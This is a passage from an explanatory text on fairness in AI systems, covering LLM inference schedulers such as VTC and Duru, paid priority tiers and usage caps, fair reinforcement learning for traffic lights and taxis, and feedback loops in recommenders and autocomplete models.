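If Carla returned after being away with a count of 0 while Ana and Ben were at 50,000, the scheduler would serve only Carla until she caught up. To prevent this, VTC raises a returning customer's count to the lowest count among the customers now waiting, unless it is already higher. Customers then earn no credit for idle time, although whether they should is partly an ethical question. When Sheng and colleagues tested a version without this step, a client that had been using less than its share received much more service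 than the other client once both were overloading the server.

| Rule, on the Chatbot Arena traffic | Largest gap in service | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 760 | 777 |
| At most 5 requests a minute | 144 | 340 |
| At most 30 requests a minute | 694 | 747 |
| Lowest count, without raising returning clients | 750 | 778 |
| VTC | 368 | 779 |

The gap in the table is the total amount by which clients fell behind the one that received the most service, excluding service they never requested. VTC halved the gap without slowing the server. The strict limit of five requests a minute produced a smaller gap, but only by turning away so many requests that the server did less than half as much work.

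VTC also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If customers A and B both have requests waiting throughout some period, the weighted amounts of work they receive, W, satisfy

|W(A) − W(B)| ≤ 2 × max(w₁L, w₂M)

where L is the largest number of input tokens in a request and M is the number of tokens that fit in the batch. The limit does not grow with time. The test server had room for 10,000 tokens, so two customers who queued all day could differ by at most 40,000 in weighted tokens, or 20,000 output tokens. The researchers proved that no scheduler of this general kind can guarantee a limit less than half as large.

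The guarantee depends on the server finishing every request it starts and on the weights reflecting the computing resources the work actually uses. It also applies to each account separately, so someone with three accounts could get three shares. And it provides little assurance about how long any one request will take. VTC limits how long a light user's request waits to enter the batch, but the limit grows with the number of other customers.

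A server can do equal amounts of work for its customers and still leave one with long delays. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one customer sent heavy traffic and another sent modest traffic. The customer with modest traffic waited 3.2 seconds for the first token of an answer under the paper's own system, FairInference. The wait was about a minute and a half (28 times as long) under VTC and about three and a half minutes (66 times as long) with no fairness rule. FairInference guarantees that a token that would arrive after d seconds on a private machine with the customer's fair share of capacity will arrive within d + δ seconds on the shared one. The operator chooses δ, and the guarantee covers only customers who stay within their fair share.

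### Jobs with hundreds of calls

These methods suit customers who ask one question at a time. A coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs tests by itself, calls the model again after almost every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two such programs, Claude Code and Codex. The median session included 15 calls that the program made without a new instruction from the developer. The 99th percentile, which only one session in a hundred exceeds, was 1,107 calls. At list prices, the median session cost was $0.61 and the 99th percentile was $178.

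Small delays add up over many calls. One extra second on each of 1,107 calls adds more than 18 minutes, even if every call meets a guarantee of δ = 1.

Token counts also become a poorer measure of the server's work. In the median call in Zhu and colleagues' records, the model used about 119,000 tokens of stored history and wrote only 214. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that as the history grew from about 4,000 tokens to 123,000, two models took around three times as long to write each token. A third model, which stores its history more compactly, slowed by only a tenth.

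A session's history occupies memory even while the coding agent is running a test or its user is away. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a day's records from three commercial services, sessions spent far more time idle with stored data than running. The server can keep an idle session's data in the chip's memory, which blocks other customers, or clear the data and reload or recompute everything when the session resumes.

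### Measuring how much sharing slows a job

Lee and colleagues measure fairness over a whole job, meaning everything a coding agent does in one session. A job's slowdown is the time it takes on the shared machine divided by the time it would take alone:

S = (waiting time + running time on the shared machine) / running time alone

Time the coding agent spends running its own tools does not count. Suppose two jobs each wait ten seconds and then run at full speed. A job that needs two seconds takes 12, a slowdown of 6, while a job that needs 100 seconds takes 110, a slowdown of 1.1. Both users lose ten seconds, so using this measure implies that people with longer jobs should accept longer delays.

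A high slowdown may mean only that the server is busy. Normalized slowdown therefore compares what a job received with what it would have received if all active jobs had shared the machines equally:

U = (1 / running time alone) × ∫ ρ(t) dt

Here ρ(t) is the job's equal share of the machine at time t, as a fraction of full speed, and the integral covers the time the job spent waiting or running. A value of U = 1 means the job received exactly an equal share. If four jobs compete for one machine throughout, ρ is always 1/4. With an equal share, the two-second job that took 12 seconds would have received 12 × 1/4 = 3 seconds of work in that time. It needed only 2, so U = 1.5. Its slowdown of 6 is the product of 4, from the load, and 1.5, from unequal treatment. For the 100-second job, U = 110 × 1/4 / 100, or about 0.28, which means it received far more than an equal share.

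The server can't measure how long a job would have taken if it had run alone, so Lee and colleagues estimate it by timing the model on an otherwise empty machine at various text lengths. In their checks, the estimates were off by at most 4.2%.

They used this measure to examine the effect of keeping idle sessions' data in a server's memory. They replayed 100 recorded jobs from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, on a single chip with 18 running at a time. Compared with first come, first served, keeping the data lowered the median normalized slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0, because returning jobs no longer had to wait while the server rebuilt their history. But the 99th percentile, which an operator looking only at the typical job would miss, rose from 6.6 to 10.7. A job at that level gets less than a tenth of the service it would have received under equal sharing, because other sessions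 hold the memory it needs.

The effect was larger with Continuum, a method that predicts how long each session's data is worth keeping. On the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the server did up to 3.5 times as much work with Continuum as with first come, first served. But as more jobs ran at once, Continuum's 99th-percentile normalized slowdown rose from 3.5 to 25.5.

### Duru

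Lee and colleagues designed a scheduler called Duru to help the most delayed jobs without giving up this efficiency. Its aim resembles maximin, except that a 99th percentile doesn't measure how badly the last 1% fare.

Duru keeps a running estimate of each job's normalized slowdown. Both the router, which assigns jobs to machines, and the machines themselves consider waiting jobs in order, starting with the one furthest behind. If that job doesn't fit in the available memory, they skip it for now and try the next, so the memory isn't wasted. A new job has no completed work to calculate a score from, so Duru uses an estimate of what its next five processing steps will require.

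This ordering can't help a job if idle sessions hold all the memory. Duru therefore admits a waiting job once its score reaches a threshold, even if the memory budget is full. It then pauses sessions that are busy with their own tools to bring memory use back within the budget. The researchers set the threshold at 1, the point at which a job begins to fall behind its equal share. Too high a threshold leaves some jobs waiting a long time, while too low a threshold makes the server clear and rebuild data so often that everyone can end up worse off.

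Across 15 combinations of model, workload and chip, Duru cut the 99th-percentile normalized slowdown by a geometric mean of 44.4% compared with an NVIDIA scheduling system, while doing between 91.8% and 127.4% as much work. The slowdown fell by between 13.8% and 79.5% in 14 of the combinations. It rose in the other, which combined Copilot jobs with one model on NVIDIA chips. Those jobs often added long new inputs, and processing them slowed the other jobs in the batch, which a better queue can't prevent.

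The number of chips matters too, because jobs run slowly on a server with too few, even if they share it equally. Duru adds chips when the 99th percentile of ordinary slowdown approaches 5. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of Copilot traffic, 97.4% of jobs under Duru finished within five times the time they would have needed alone, compared with 93.4% under NVIDIA's system. Duru used 76 chips on average, while NVIDIA's system used 89. All of these tests used recorded or simulated traffic, so they don't show how customers would react. Customers who learn that the scheduler favours jobs that have fallen behind might split their work into many short jobs.

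Duru divides the server fairly among jobs, but not necessarily among people. A job gets one share even if it starts several helper programs, so a user gains nothing by adding helpers. But a user who starts ten separate jobs gets ten shares. VTC avoids this by counting all of a customer's work together.

### Paid priority and usage caps

VTC and Duru treat all customers as equals by default, but most providers also sell better service. According to Google's *Priority inference*, priority requests to its Gemini models cost 75% to 100% more than standard ones and go ahead of them. Flex requests cost half the standard price and have a target wait of one to 15 minutes, and Google may drop them when demand is high. Under Mistral's *Priority Tier*, paying customers go through a separate queue ahead of standard traffic when load is high. Anthropic has stopped selling its tier that went ahead of all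 other requests and now offers it only to customers with existing contracts, according to its *Service tiers*.

Other products sell speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives answers up to 2.5 times faster, at double the standard price for the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Fast mode* generates text up to 2.5 times faster without changing the model, although the wait for the first token may not change much. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a tier up to 14 times faster than standard, using Cerebras chips. Capacity was limited, so customers could not get access just by paying. OpenAI chose them partly by how well their work suited the service, according to its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*.

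Most providers also cap how much each customer can use. Anthropic says in *Rate limits* that one purpose of its caps is to "ensure fair distribution of resources among users". Its standard caps for Claude Opus 5.5 range from 2 million input tokens a minute in the lowest tier to 10 million in the highest. Anthropic describes them as maximums, not guaranteed minimums. Input that the server has already stored doesn't count towards the cap, so a customer who reuses 80% of each request can send five times as many tokens. Stored text is exempt because reading it takes less computation, but the exemption also favours long-running coding agents, whose stored data can keep other people waiting.

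Anthropic also caps how much Claude subscribers can use. It introduced weekly limits in August 2025, mainly because some people ran Claude Code around the clock, according to Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic's Claude*. When demand exceeded capacity in March 2026, the company made the five-hour allowance run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, were the most affected, while only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan noticed a real difference. The measure ended on 6 May, according to Verdent. In October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to the $200-a-month plan but kept their weekly limit, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

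### When payment justifies better service

Providers can argue that when one session costs $0.61 and another $178, a flat price with no cap would make light users pay for heavy ones. Tiered prices also give the scheduler information it lacks about which tasks are urgent. Google recommends priority for tasks such as fraud detection and live customer support, where delays do serious damage. A company that needs a thousand documents summarised by tomorrow can choose the half-price service and leave the fast queue to others. If customers know how urgent their work is and pay accordingly, everyone can do better than in a single queue. Income from the expensive tiers can also pay for more chips.

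However, willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. A bank may pay double to speed up a routine report, while a student with a deadline that night can't afford to. Selling priority to the bank then raises revenue but may lower total benefit, which is the utilitarian's own measure. Cost does not fully explain the prices either. When Anthropic's $200 plan had a session cap, it allowed 20 times as much use per session as the $20 plan for ten times the price, so people who could afford it paid half as much for each unit of session use.

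Whether paid priority is fair depends largely on whether it makes other users worse off. Moving one request forward in a queue moves others back, and the people who wait longer have neither agreed to this nor received any of the money. Payment is easier to defend when it buys capacity that would not otherwise exist, such as extra chips, or when the provider guarantees everyone else a minimum. Google and OpenAI publish prices and speeds for their faster services but not how much longer standard customers wait as a result, so outsiders can't easily judge the effect.

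A weighted version of VTC could provide such a minimum. It divides each customer's count by a weight, so a customer who pays more and has a weight of 2 gets twice as much work done as one with a weight of 1 when both have requests waiting. If ten customers of each kind are waiting, those who pay more get two thirds of the server and the others get a third. Under strict priority, the ten who pay more could take all of it. Google reduces this risk by limiting each customer's priority traffic to 0.3 times the standard rate limit by default and treating the excess as standard. But the limit applies to each customer separately, so if enough customers bought priority, their requests could still crowd out the standard queue.

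## Traffic lights and taxis trained to serve every road and district

VTC and Duru follow rules that engineers wrote. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns its policy from rewards, so choosing the reward is its designers' main way of deciding who gets served. Researchers have studied the consequences in two simulations. In one, the agent controls the traffic lights at a junction, and its users are the queues on each road. In the other, it drives a taxi that serves several districts.

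Suppose a taxi works ten hours a day for two districts, and both always have passengers waiting. A trip takes 10 minutes in the near district and 30 minutes in the far one. If the agent receives one unit of reward per trip, it makes 60 trips a day in the near district and none in the far one, because each far trip takes as long as three near ones. The same can happen at a junction where a green light lets through ten cars on a main road but two on a side road. If both queues never empty, an agent that minimises total waiting time keeps the side road on red.

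Raising the reward for far trips only changes which district the agent neglects. It serves only the near district when a far trip earns less than three times as much as a near one, and only the far district above that ratio. Fan and colleagues searched for fixed weights that would make the agent serve everyone in their own simulated taxi problem and found none.

### A separate reward for each road

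Siddique, Weng and Zimmer simulated a busy junction of four roads with two lanes each. At each step the agent chooses which lanes get a green light for the next ten seconds, and a change adds four seconds of yellow. It knows the current lights and, for each lane, how long the cars have waited and how densely they are packed. The usual reward is the total waiting time with a minus sign. The researchers replaced it with one entry per road:

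r = (−W₁, −W₂, −W₃, −W₄)

where Wᵢ is the waiting time of all the cars on road i. They then trained the agent to maximise the generalized Gini function of the four returns. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. During training, the program estimates each road's expected return J, ranks the roads from worst to best and changes the parameters a little:

θ ← θ + η(w₁∇J₍₁₎ + w₂∇J₍₂₎ + w₃∇J₍₃₎ + w₄∇J₍₄₎)

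J₍₁₎ is the return of the worst-served road, ∇J₍₁₎ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, and η is the size of the step. Ordinary training gives all four roads the same weight. Here the weight halves with each step from the worst-served road to the best-served, so an improvement for the worst-served road counts eight times as much as an equal improvement for the best-served one. The program keeps re-ranking the roads, so when a different road becomes the worst served, it gets the largest weight.

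The researchers made fair versions of three standard algorithms. Two of them, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly, as above, and the third, DQN, learns how valuable each action is. The researchers compared each fair version with its original, and compared all six with random lights and with a fixed cycle tuned over many simulations. The fair versions spread waiting more evenly than the originals, and fair PPO had the highest generalized Gini score. The originals had shorter average waits, though the researchers describe the difference as limited. All six had shorter average waits than the fixed cycle.

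This training doesn't guarantee that everyone gets something. With two users, halving the weights gives two thirds and one third. In the taxi example, 60 near trips and no far ones score 60/3 = 20, while 15 trips for each district score only 15, so the agent would still ignore the far district. It would choose the even split only if the larger weight were more than three times the smaller.

### A taxi that keeps count of past trips

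Fan and colleagues train their agent to maximize Nash welfare, which is zero whenever a district gets nothing. In the taxi example, Nash welfare is the product of the two trip counts, and it is largest when the taxi divides its time equally.

| Rule | Near trips | Far trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Generalized Gini function (2/3, 1/3) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Nash welfare | 30 | 10 | 40 |
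| Maximin | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Their method, Welfare Q-learning, adapts a standard algorithm that stores a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, namely the reward the agent can expect from then on. Welfare Q-learning stores a list instead, with one entry per user. After each action it updates the list:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the list of rewards just received, s′ is the new situation, and a* is the next action whose predicted list has the highest Nash welfare. The update moves the old prediction a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the rewards just received and the discounted prediction of later rewards.

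When the agent chooses an action, it also takes account of what each user has received so far in the run. It picks the action with the highest value of

W(R + γᵗQ(s, a))

where W is Nash welfare, R is the list of returns so far and t is the number of steps taken. Suppose the taxi has made nine near trips and two far ones, and looks only half an hour ahead. Three more near trips would bring the product to 12 × 2 = 24, and one far trip would bring it to 9 × 3 = 27, so it goes to the far district. After six near trips and three far ones, it would choose the near district.

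Fan and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a taxi carries one passenger at a time and each route counts as a user. They compared it with three alternatives:

- a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights that gave the best Nash welfare
- a policy that serves one route at a time and switches at the best fixed interval, which was 227 steps
- their own learned table, used without the record of past rewards

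Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward, while the weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare. Switching between routes did nearly as well as Welfare Q-learning on the taxi problem, but worse on a second problem, where the agent had to collect three kinds of resource that appeared at random places. When the researchers raised the value of one resource to 50 in the second problem, the weighted-sum agent abandoned another resource to collect it, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same mix.

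This method faces two obstacles in a large service. Learning slowed as the number of users grew, because the table needs an entry for every user in every combination of situation and action. The table always settles on stable values, but the resulting policy may not be the best one. Fan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare.

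### Changing the weights after training

These early methods fix the welfare function before training, so a city that later decided to give more weight to its worst-served roads would have to retrain the controller. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose ways to avoid this retraining.

Siddique, Li and Cao train a single network that takes the weights of the generalized Gini function as an input. Training samples many sets of weights, so the operator can later enter new ones and get a suitable policy. In a simulated conservation problem involving sea otters and abalone, the shellfish they eat, the network kept the two populations more balanced than an earlier weighted-sum method when given weights not used in training. The three versions of their method also had the highest generalized Gini scores in simulations of resource gathering and of advertising seven products in a web shop. In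 resource gathering, the best-scoring version had a relatively unequal distribution because it collected more overall.

Another approach leaves the original agent alone and adjusts its choices as it runs. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, train a second, small network on records of the original agent's behaviour, with some random actions mixed in. This network estimates how much each action would add to welfare, given what every user has received so far. The chance of taking an action then becomes proportional to

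π(a | s) × exp(λF(s, R, a))

where π is the original policy, F is the second network's rescaled score and λ sets how strongly it counts. At λ = 0 the agent behaves as before. The operator must be able to observe each user's reward separately, even though the original agent learned only from the total.

In the otter problem this steering produced the most even populations of any method tested. It did much less in a problem with four crops, which stand in for users:

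| Agent | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same agent, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on the generalized Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Training for fairness from the start reduced the total by 31% and gave the worst crop a meaningful share. Steering left the worst crop with almost nothing but raised the total, which means the ordinary agent had not found the best policy even for maximizing the total. Training for fairness was also unreliable, since the worst crop still got nothing when the researchers used A2C instead of PPO.

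Other recent work changes what the agent learns from. *FairDICE* (2025) learns from recorded data, which would suit a junction where testing bad policies on real drivers is unacceptable. Adjusting a single parameter moves its objective from the utilitarian sum through Nash welfare towards maximin, though the demonstrations of this use small artificial problems. Siddique, Sinha and Cao's *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers cases where nobody can write down the users' rewards. The agent infers them from a teacher's judgements about which of two outcomes is fairer overall. The teachers were simulated, with errors and short-sightedness deliberately built in.

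The operator may also not know which welfare function to choose. The short lists of policies that Kim and colleagues propose cover the whole p-mean family. Their algorithm starts at a p so low that the best policy for it is also nearly the best for maximin. With four users and a target of 90% of the best possible score, that p is about −13. The algorithm then searches for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target, trains a new policy at that p, and repeats this until it reaches p = 1, the utilitarian sum. The number of policies depends on the target and the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, but doesn't grow with the number of users. The proof assumes that every reward is positive.

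Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a taxi problem with four routes, using policies trained by Welfare Q-learning. Three policies were enough to reach 97% of the best available score at every p, while three policies trained for randomly chosen values of p reached only 65%. With eight policies, the algorithm reached 87%, a drop the researchers attributed to randomness in training. Finding the three policies took 44 searches for a best policy. A version that used only three searches reached 92%.

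### Averaging before or after scoring

The order of averaging and scoring determined earlier whether a coin toss counted as fair, and it can also change which policy an agent learns. Suppose Ana and another person both want a taxi that has time for one ride. The agent can pick Ana every time, toss a coin, or offer a shared ride, which is worth 0.45 to each of them because of the detour.

| Policy | Total expected benefit | Smallest expected benefit | Average of the smallest benefit in each run |
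|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared ride | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both columns use maximin, which favors the option with the highest minimum. The middle column shows the lowest expected return among users, which is highest for the coin toss. The shared ride ranks first in the last column, which shows expected welfare, the lowest return in each run averaged over all runs.

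But expected welfare has its own weakness, because it scores the coin toss no higher than always choosing Ana. The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967, objecting to an argument by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had argued in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond imagined a benefit that could go to either of two people, with both outcomes equally good for society. Harsanyi's rules imply that tossing a coin is then no better than giving the benefit to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance, so he rejected the rule that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them.

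Expected welfare always follows the rule that Diamond rejected, even when the welfare function is maximin or Nash welfare. Any symmetric function gives the same score to a run in which Ana gets the ride and a run in which the other person does, so a lottery between the two runs also gets that score. Someone who accepts Diamond's objection but also thinks a policy is unfair if every run leaves somebody with nothing needs a score that counts people's chances as well as their outcomes, which neither order of averaging does alone.

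The papers differ on which quantity they optimise, and sometimes misdescribe it. Fan and colleagues optimise expected welfare, which means scoring each run and then averaging the scores. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer's A2C and PPO versions optimise the welfare of expected returns, which means averaging each user's returns across runs and then scoring the averages. Their DQN version optimises expected welfare because that is easier to compute step by step. Kim and colleagues use expected welfare for the taxi and the welfare of expected returns for disaster relief and health calls. The paper on steering a trained agent rejects expected welfare as unable to ensure fairness, but its central theorem shows that its own method maximises expected welfare.

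The choice affects whether randomness can help and how hard it is to compute the best policy. An agent judged on expected returns may do best by acting at random, as with the coin, but randomness never raises expected welfare above that of the best fixed plan. In problems small enough to list every situation, an algorithm can efficiently find the best policy for Nash welfare of expected returns, but Fan and colleagues' intractability result applies to expected Nash welfare.

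If the agent tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets each of 100 rides, both can expect 50, and the unluckier one gets about 46 on average, so the two scores are close. The gap between the scores stays large when each person needs help only once, or when early luck decides who gets served from then on.

### Never favouring a worse action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in a paper also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define fairness without a welfare function. Their example is a firm that decides which applicants to target, and they want to protect people from unfair treatment while the agent is still learning. An agent is fair by their definition if, with high probability, it never gives one action a higher chance than another unless the first has a higher long-run value:

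if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b), then the chance of a must be at least the chance of b

Q* is the most reward the agent can expect after taking a given action. This reward belongs to the firm, so the definition concerns merit rather than how benefits are spread. If the reward is total trips, a taxi that never visits the far district satisfies the definition. The researchers call their requirement minimal, and it even allows an agent to favour one group when that group is the better choice but pick at random when the other group is.

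Even this minimal rule makes learning extremely slow. In one example, an agent faces a chain of 20 situations, where one action moves it a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every situation gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. Until the agent reaches the end, it has no evidence of whether going forward is better, so the rule requires it to choose by coin toss. It needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. With 30 situations it takes about a billion. An ordinary learning agent isn't bound by the rule, so it can try going forward 19 times in a row.

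The problem remains if the agent may favour a worse action by a small probability, but allowing it to favour an action that is only slightly worse does help. For this version, the researchers give an algorithm whose learning time no longer grows exponentially with the number of situations. The time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which they prove is unavoidable. At γ = 0.99, the value Siddique, Weng and Zimmer used for traffic, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the guarantee has little practical use for agents that plan far ahead. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, and the researchers leave open whether a stronger rule could bind the agent over time.

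### Equal returns for groups

Return parity concerns what groups receive over the whole period. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected returns of two groups to differ by at most a small amount ε:

|G₀ − G₁| ≤ ε

Parity alone doesn't measure how much good the agent does, so Chi and colleagues maximise the groups' combined return, weighted by group size, with parity as a constraint.

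Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. Suppose one group starts in a situation that gives a steady reward, the other starts in one that gives none, and no action moves anybody between them. The agent then can't change the gap between the groups' rewards. More generally, Chi and colleagues show that the gap is at most the sum of three terms, which measure how much the groups differ in the rewards they get from the same treatment, in how the agent treats them, and in the situations they end up in. If the groups differ only in their situations, the agent can narrow the gap by leading both into similar ones.

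Their method pursues this indirectly, by training a recommender whose internal description of users' situations looks similar for both groups. It adjusts only the description of the group that is doing better, to avoid harming the other. They tested it with simulated users based on film and book ratings, comparing women with men and younger people with older ones. When the descriptions were aligned more often, the gap narrowed and the total return fell in all three comparisons. Every simulated user stayed for 32 recommendations, however poor they were, so the tests leave out what happens when badly served people stop using the system.

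## Predictive text and recommenders that serve minorities worse over time

People who get poor service from an app can stop using it. If the company then retrains its model on current users' data, the new model has fewer examples from people like those who left, and may serve similar users who stayed even worse. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which an agent's decisions change its users or its data, which then change its later decisions. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers with those accents stop using it, and the recogniser is then trained mainly on other people's speech.

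Here the agent's accuracy determines how much each user benefits. Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where loss measures how bad the answers are for a user. Like the utilitarian sum, this average does not reflect how losses are distributed among users. A group that makes up 5% of users gets only 5% of the weight, and minority raters face the same problem when companies train chatbots on people's preferences.

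### How a small imbalance grows

Hashimoto and colleagues model the number of users in each group with one equation:

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

λₖ(t) is the number of users in group k in round t, and Rₖ is their average loss. The function ν gives retention, the share of users who stay for the next round, which falls as loss rises. The last term, bₖ, is the number of new users. If 300 people join each round and 70% of users stay, the group settles at 1,000. If worse service cuts retention to 60%, the group shrinks to 750.

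In the simplest example, two groups of equal size use a model that gives everyone the same answer. One group wants the answer 1 and the other wants −1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer and what the user wants, so the average loss is lowest when the model answers 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Retention falls exponentially with loss (ν = e^(−loss)), so about 37% of each group stays. If equal numbers join each group, the groups remain equal in size.

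But suppose that chance raises the first group's share to 51%. The answer with the lowest average loss is now 0.02. The first group's loss falls to 0.96 and the second's rises to 1.04, so 38.3% of the first group stay and only 35.3% of the second. After new users arrive, the first group's share is 51.1%. While the imbalance is small, it grows by about 10% a round, doubling in about seven rounds. Eventually the model answers almost exactly 1. The second group's loss is then close to 4, and only about 2% of its members stay each round. A satisfaction survey of current users would miss most of the people who had left.

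The researchers also derive a general test. When k groups have equal sizes and equal losses, the balance is unstable if

M > (1 − ν) / (−ν′ / k)

M measures how strongly a change in the mix of users changes the groups' losses, and ν′ is the slope of the retention curve. In the example, M is 4 and the right-hand side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. If retention at a loss of 1 were still 37% but fell only half as fast with further losses, the right-hand side would be about 6.9 and small imbalances would die out.

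Some models have no such safe range. If loss is the distance instead of its square, the best answer jumps to 1 as soon as the first group is slightly larger, and no retention curve can keep the groups equal.

A similar loop can occur without retraining if new users resemble current ones. The tutorial *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates a platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. Each round, users in the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and users in the second have a 50% chance. Those who get none leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. Under these rules, the first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to about 26% in ten rounds.

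### Training on the worst plausible mix of users

An engineer could give more weight to the worst-served group, but online services often don't know who belongs to which group, or even which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst plausible mix of its users. For each candidate model, the method looks for the mix with the highest average loss:

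robust loss = the largest average loss over all mixes Q within distance r of the actual mix

The method measures the distance between mixes by chi-squared divergence. The designer chooses α, the smallest population share that the method should protect, and sets the maximum distance, r, to (1/α − 1)². For any group with at least that share, the mixes considered then include one made up entirely of that group. The group's average loss can't exceed the robust loss, so lowering the robust loss limits the loss of every such group, including groups nobody has identified.

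In practice, the method ignores users whose loss is below some level η and counts each of the others by the square of the amount above η. If η is 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 counts for 0, one with a loss of 0.7 counts for 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 counts for 1. Training therefore concentrates on the users the model serves worst.

Robust training resembles maximin and can be just as bad for the majority. Suppose 90% of users want the answer −1, 10% want 1, and a user's loss is the distance between the answer they want and the one they get. Ordinary training gives −1, so the majority has no loss and the minority has a loss of 2. Robust training gives an answer close to 0, so everyone has a loss of about 1. This roughly halves the worst-off group's loss but raises the average loss from 0.2 to about 1.

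In other cases, one model can serve both groups well. The researchers simulated a classification task in which a single rule was accurate for two groups of equal size. With ordinary training, random fluctuations gradually favoured one group, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. Accuracy stayed at about 80% with robust training.

### The autocomplete experiment

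Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They used 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English. They built five training sets, in which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets were in African-American English. They trained two simple next-word predictors on each set, one with ordinary training and one with robust training, which made ten autocomplete systems in total.

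The researchers then paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to retype ten tweets each using one of the systems. For each system, 50 people retyped tweets in one dialect and 50 in the other. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. A live test over many rounds would have cost too much, so they used these answers to simulate how many users would stay.

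For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English. The effect of higher retention accumulates over time. If the same number of users join each round, a group settles at 3.3 times that number with 70% retention and 6.7 times with 85%.

These results are weaker evidence about whether users would actually leave. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting people who speak it, and workers saying they would use a product doesn't show that they would keep using it. The satisfaction question also asked how happy workers were with the paid task as a whole. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

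The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish a neglected minority from bad data. Someone who types random characters has a high loss under any model, and an attacker can create high-loss examples. The method gives such outliers extra weight, whereas traditional robust statistics discards them. Noise can also make the robust loss a poor measure of how any real group is doing. For example, if a well-served group includes a few people with very high losses, training may concentrate on them rather than on a smaller group that is doing badly overall. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. They also advise against using theirs for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

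### Recommendations that change the user's profile

Recommenders have a second feedback loop, which can operate even if no users leave. A film service suggests films, people choose from the suggestions, and the service adds those choices to their profiles. Its next suggestions depend partly on what it showed earlier.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated this process in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They started from MovieLens 1M, a data set of about a million film ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. Women had contributed about a quarter of the ratings. The researchers tested three algorithms:

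- MostPopular, which recommends the most popular films that a user has not yet seen
- UserKNN, which finds 50 people with similar ratings and recommends what they liked
- BPR, which learns 50 hidden features that describe users and films

In each of 20 rounds, the algorithm made a list of films for every user. The simulated user picked one, favoring those near the top, and the program added it to the user's profile with an estimated rating. The algorithm then learned from the enlarged data.

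With all three algorithms, recommendations became more concentrated on popular films. If a data set has n ratings and users add K more for films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity in the data rises by Kθ/(n + K). One new film per user would raise the average by only 0.6% of θ in the first round. But the next recommendations are based on data with this higher average, so the effect builds up.

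Men's and women's profiles also became more alike, mainly because the women's changed. The women's mix of genres moved towards that of the original population, which men's ratings dominated, while the men's mix moved slightly away from it. The average woman's profile ended up further from its starting point than the average man's. The researchers stress that these are changes in the system's record of people's tastes, which may differ from what those people like.

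The simulation probably exaggerates the drift. Its users chose films only by their position on the list, whereas real users can skip a popular film that doesn't appeal to them. Women also started with fewer ratings than men, an average of 144 each compared with 174, so the same number of new films made up a larger part of their profiles. This may explain some of the difference.

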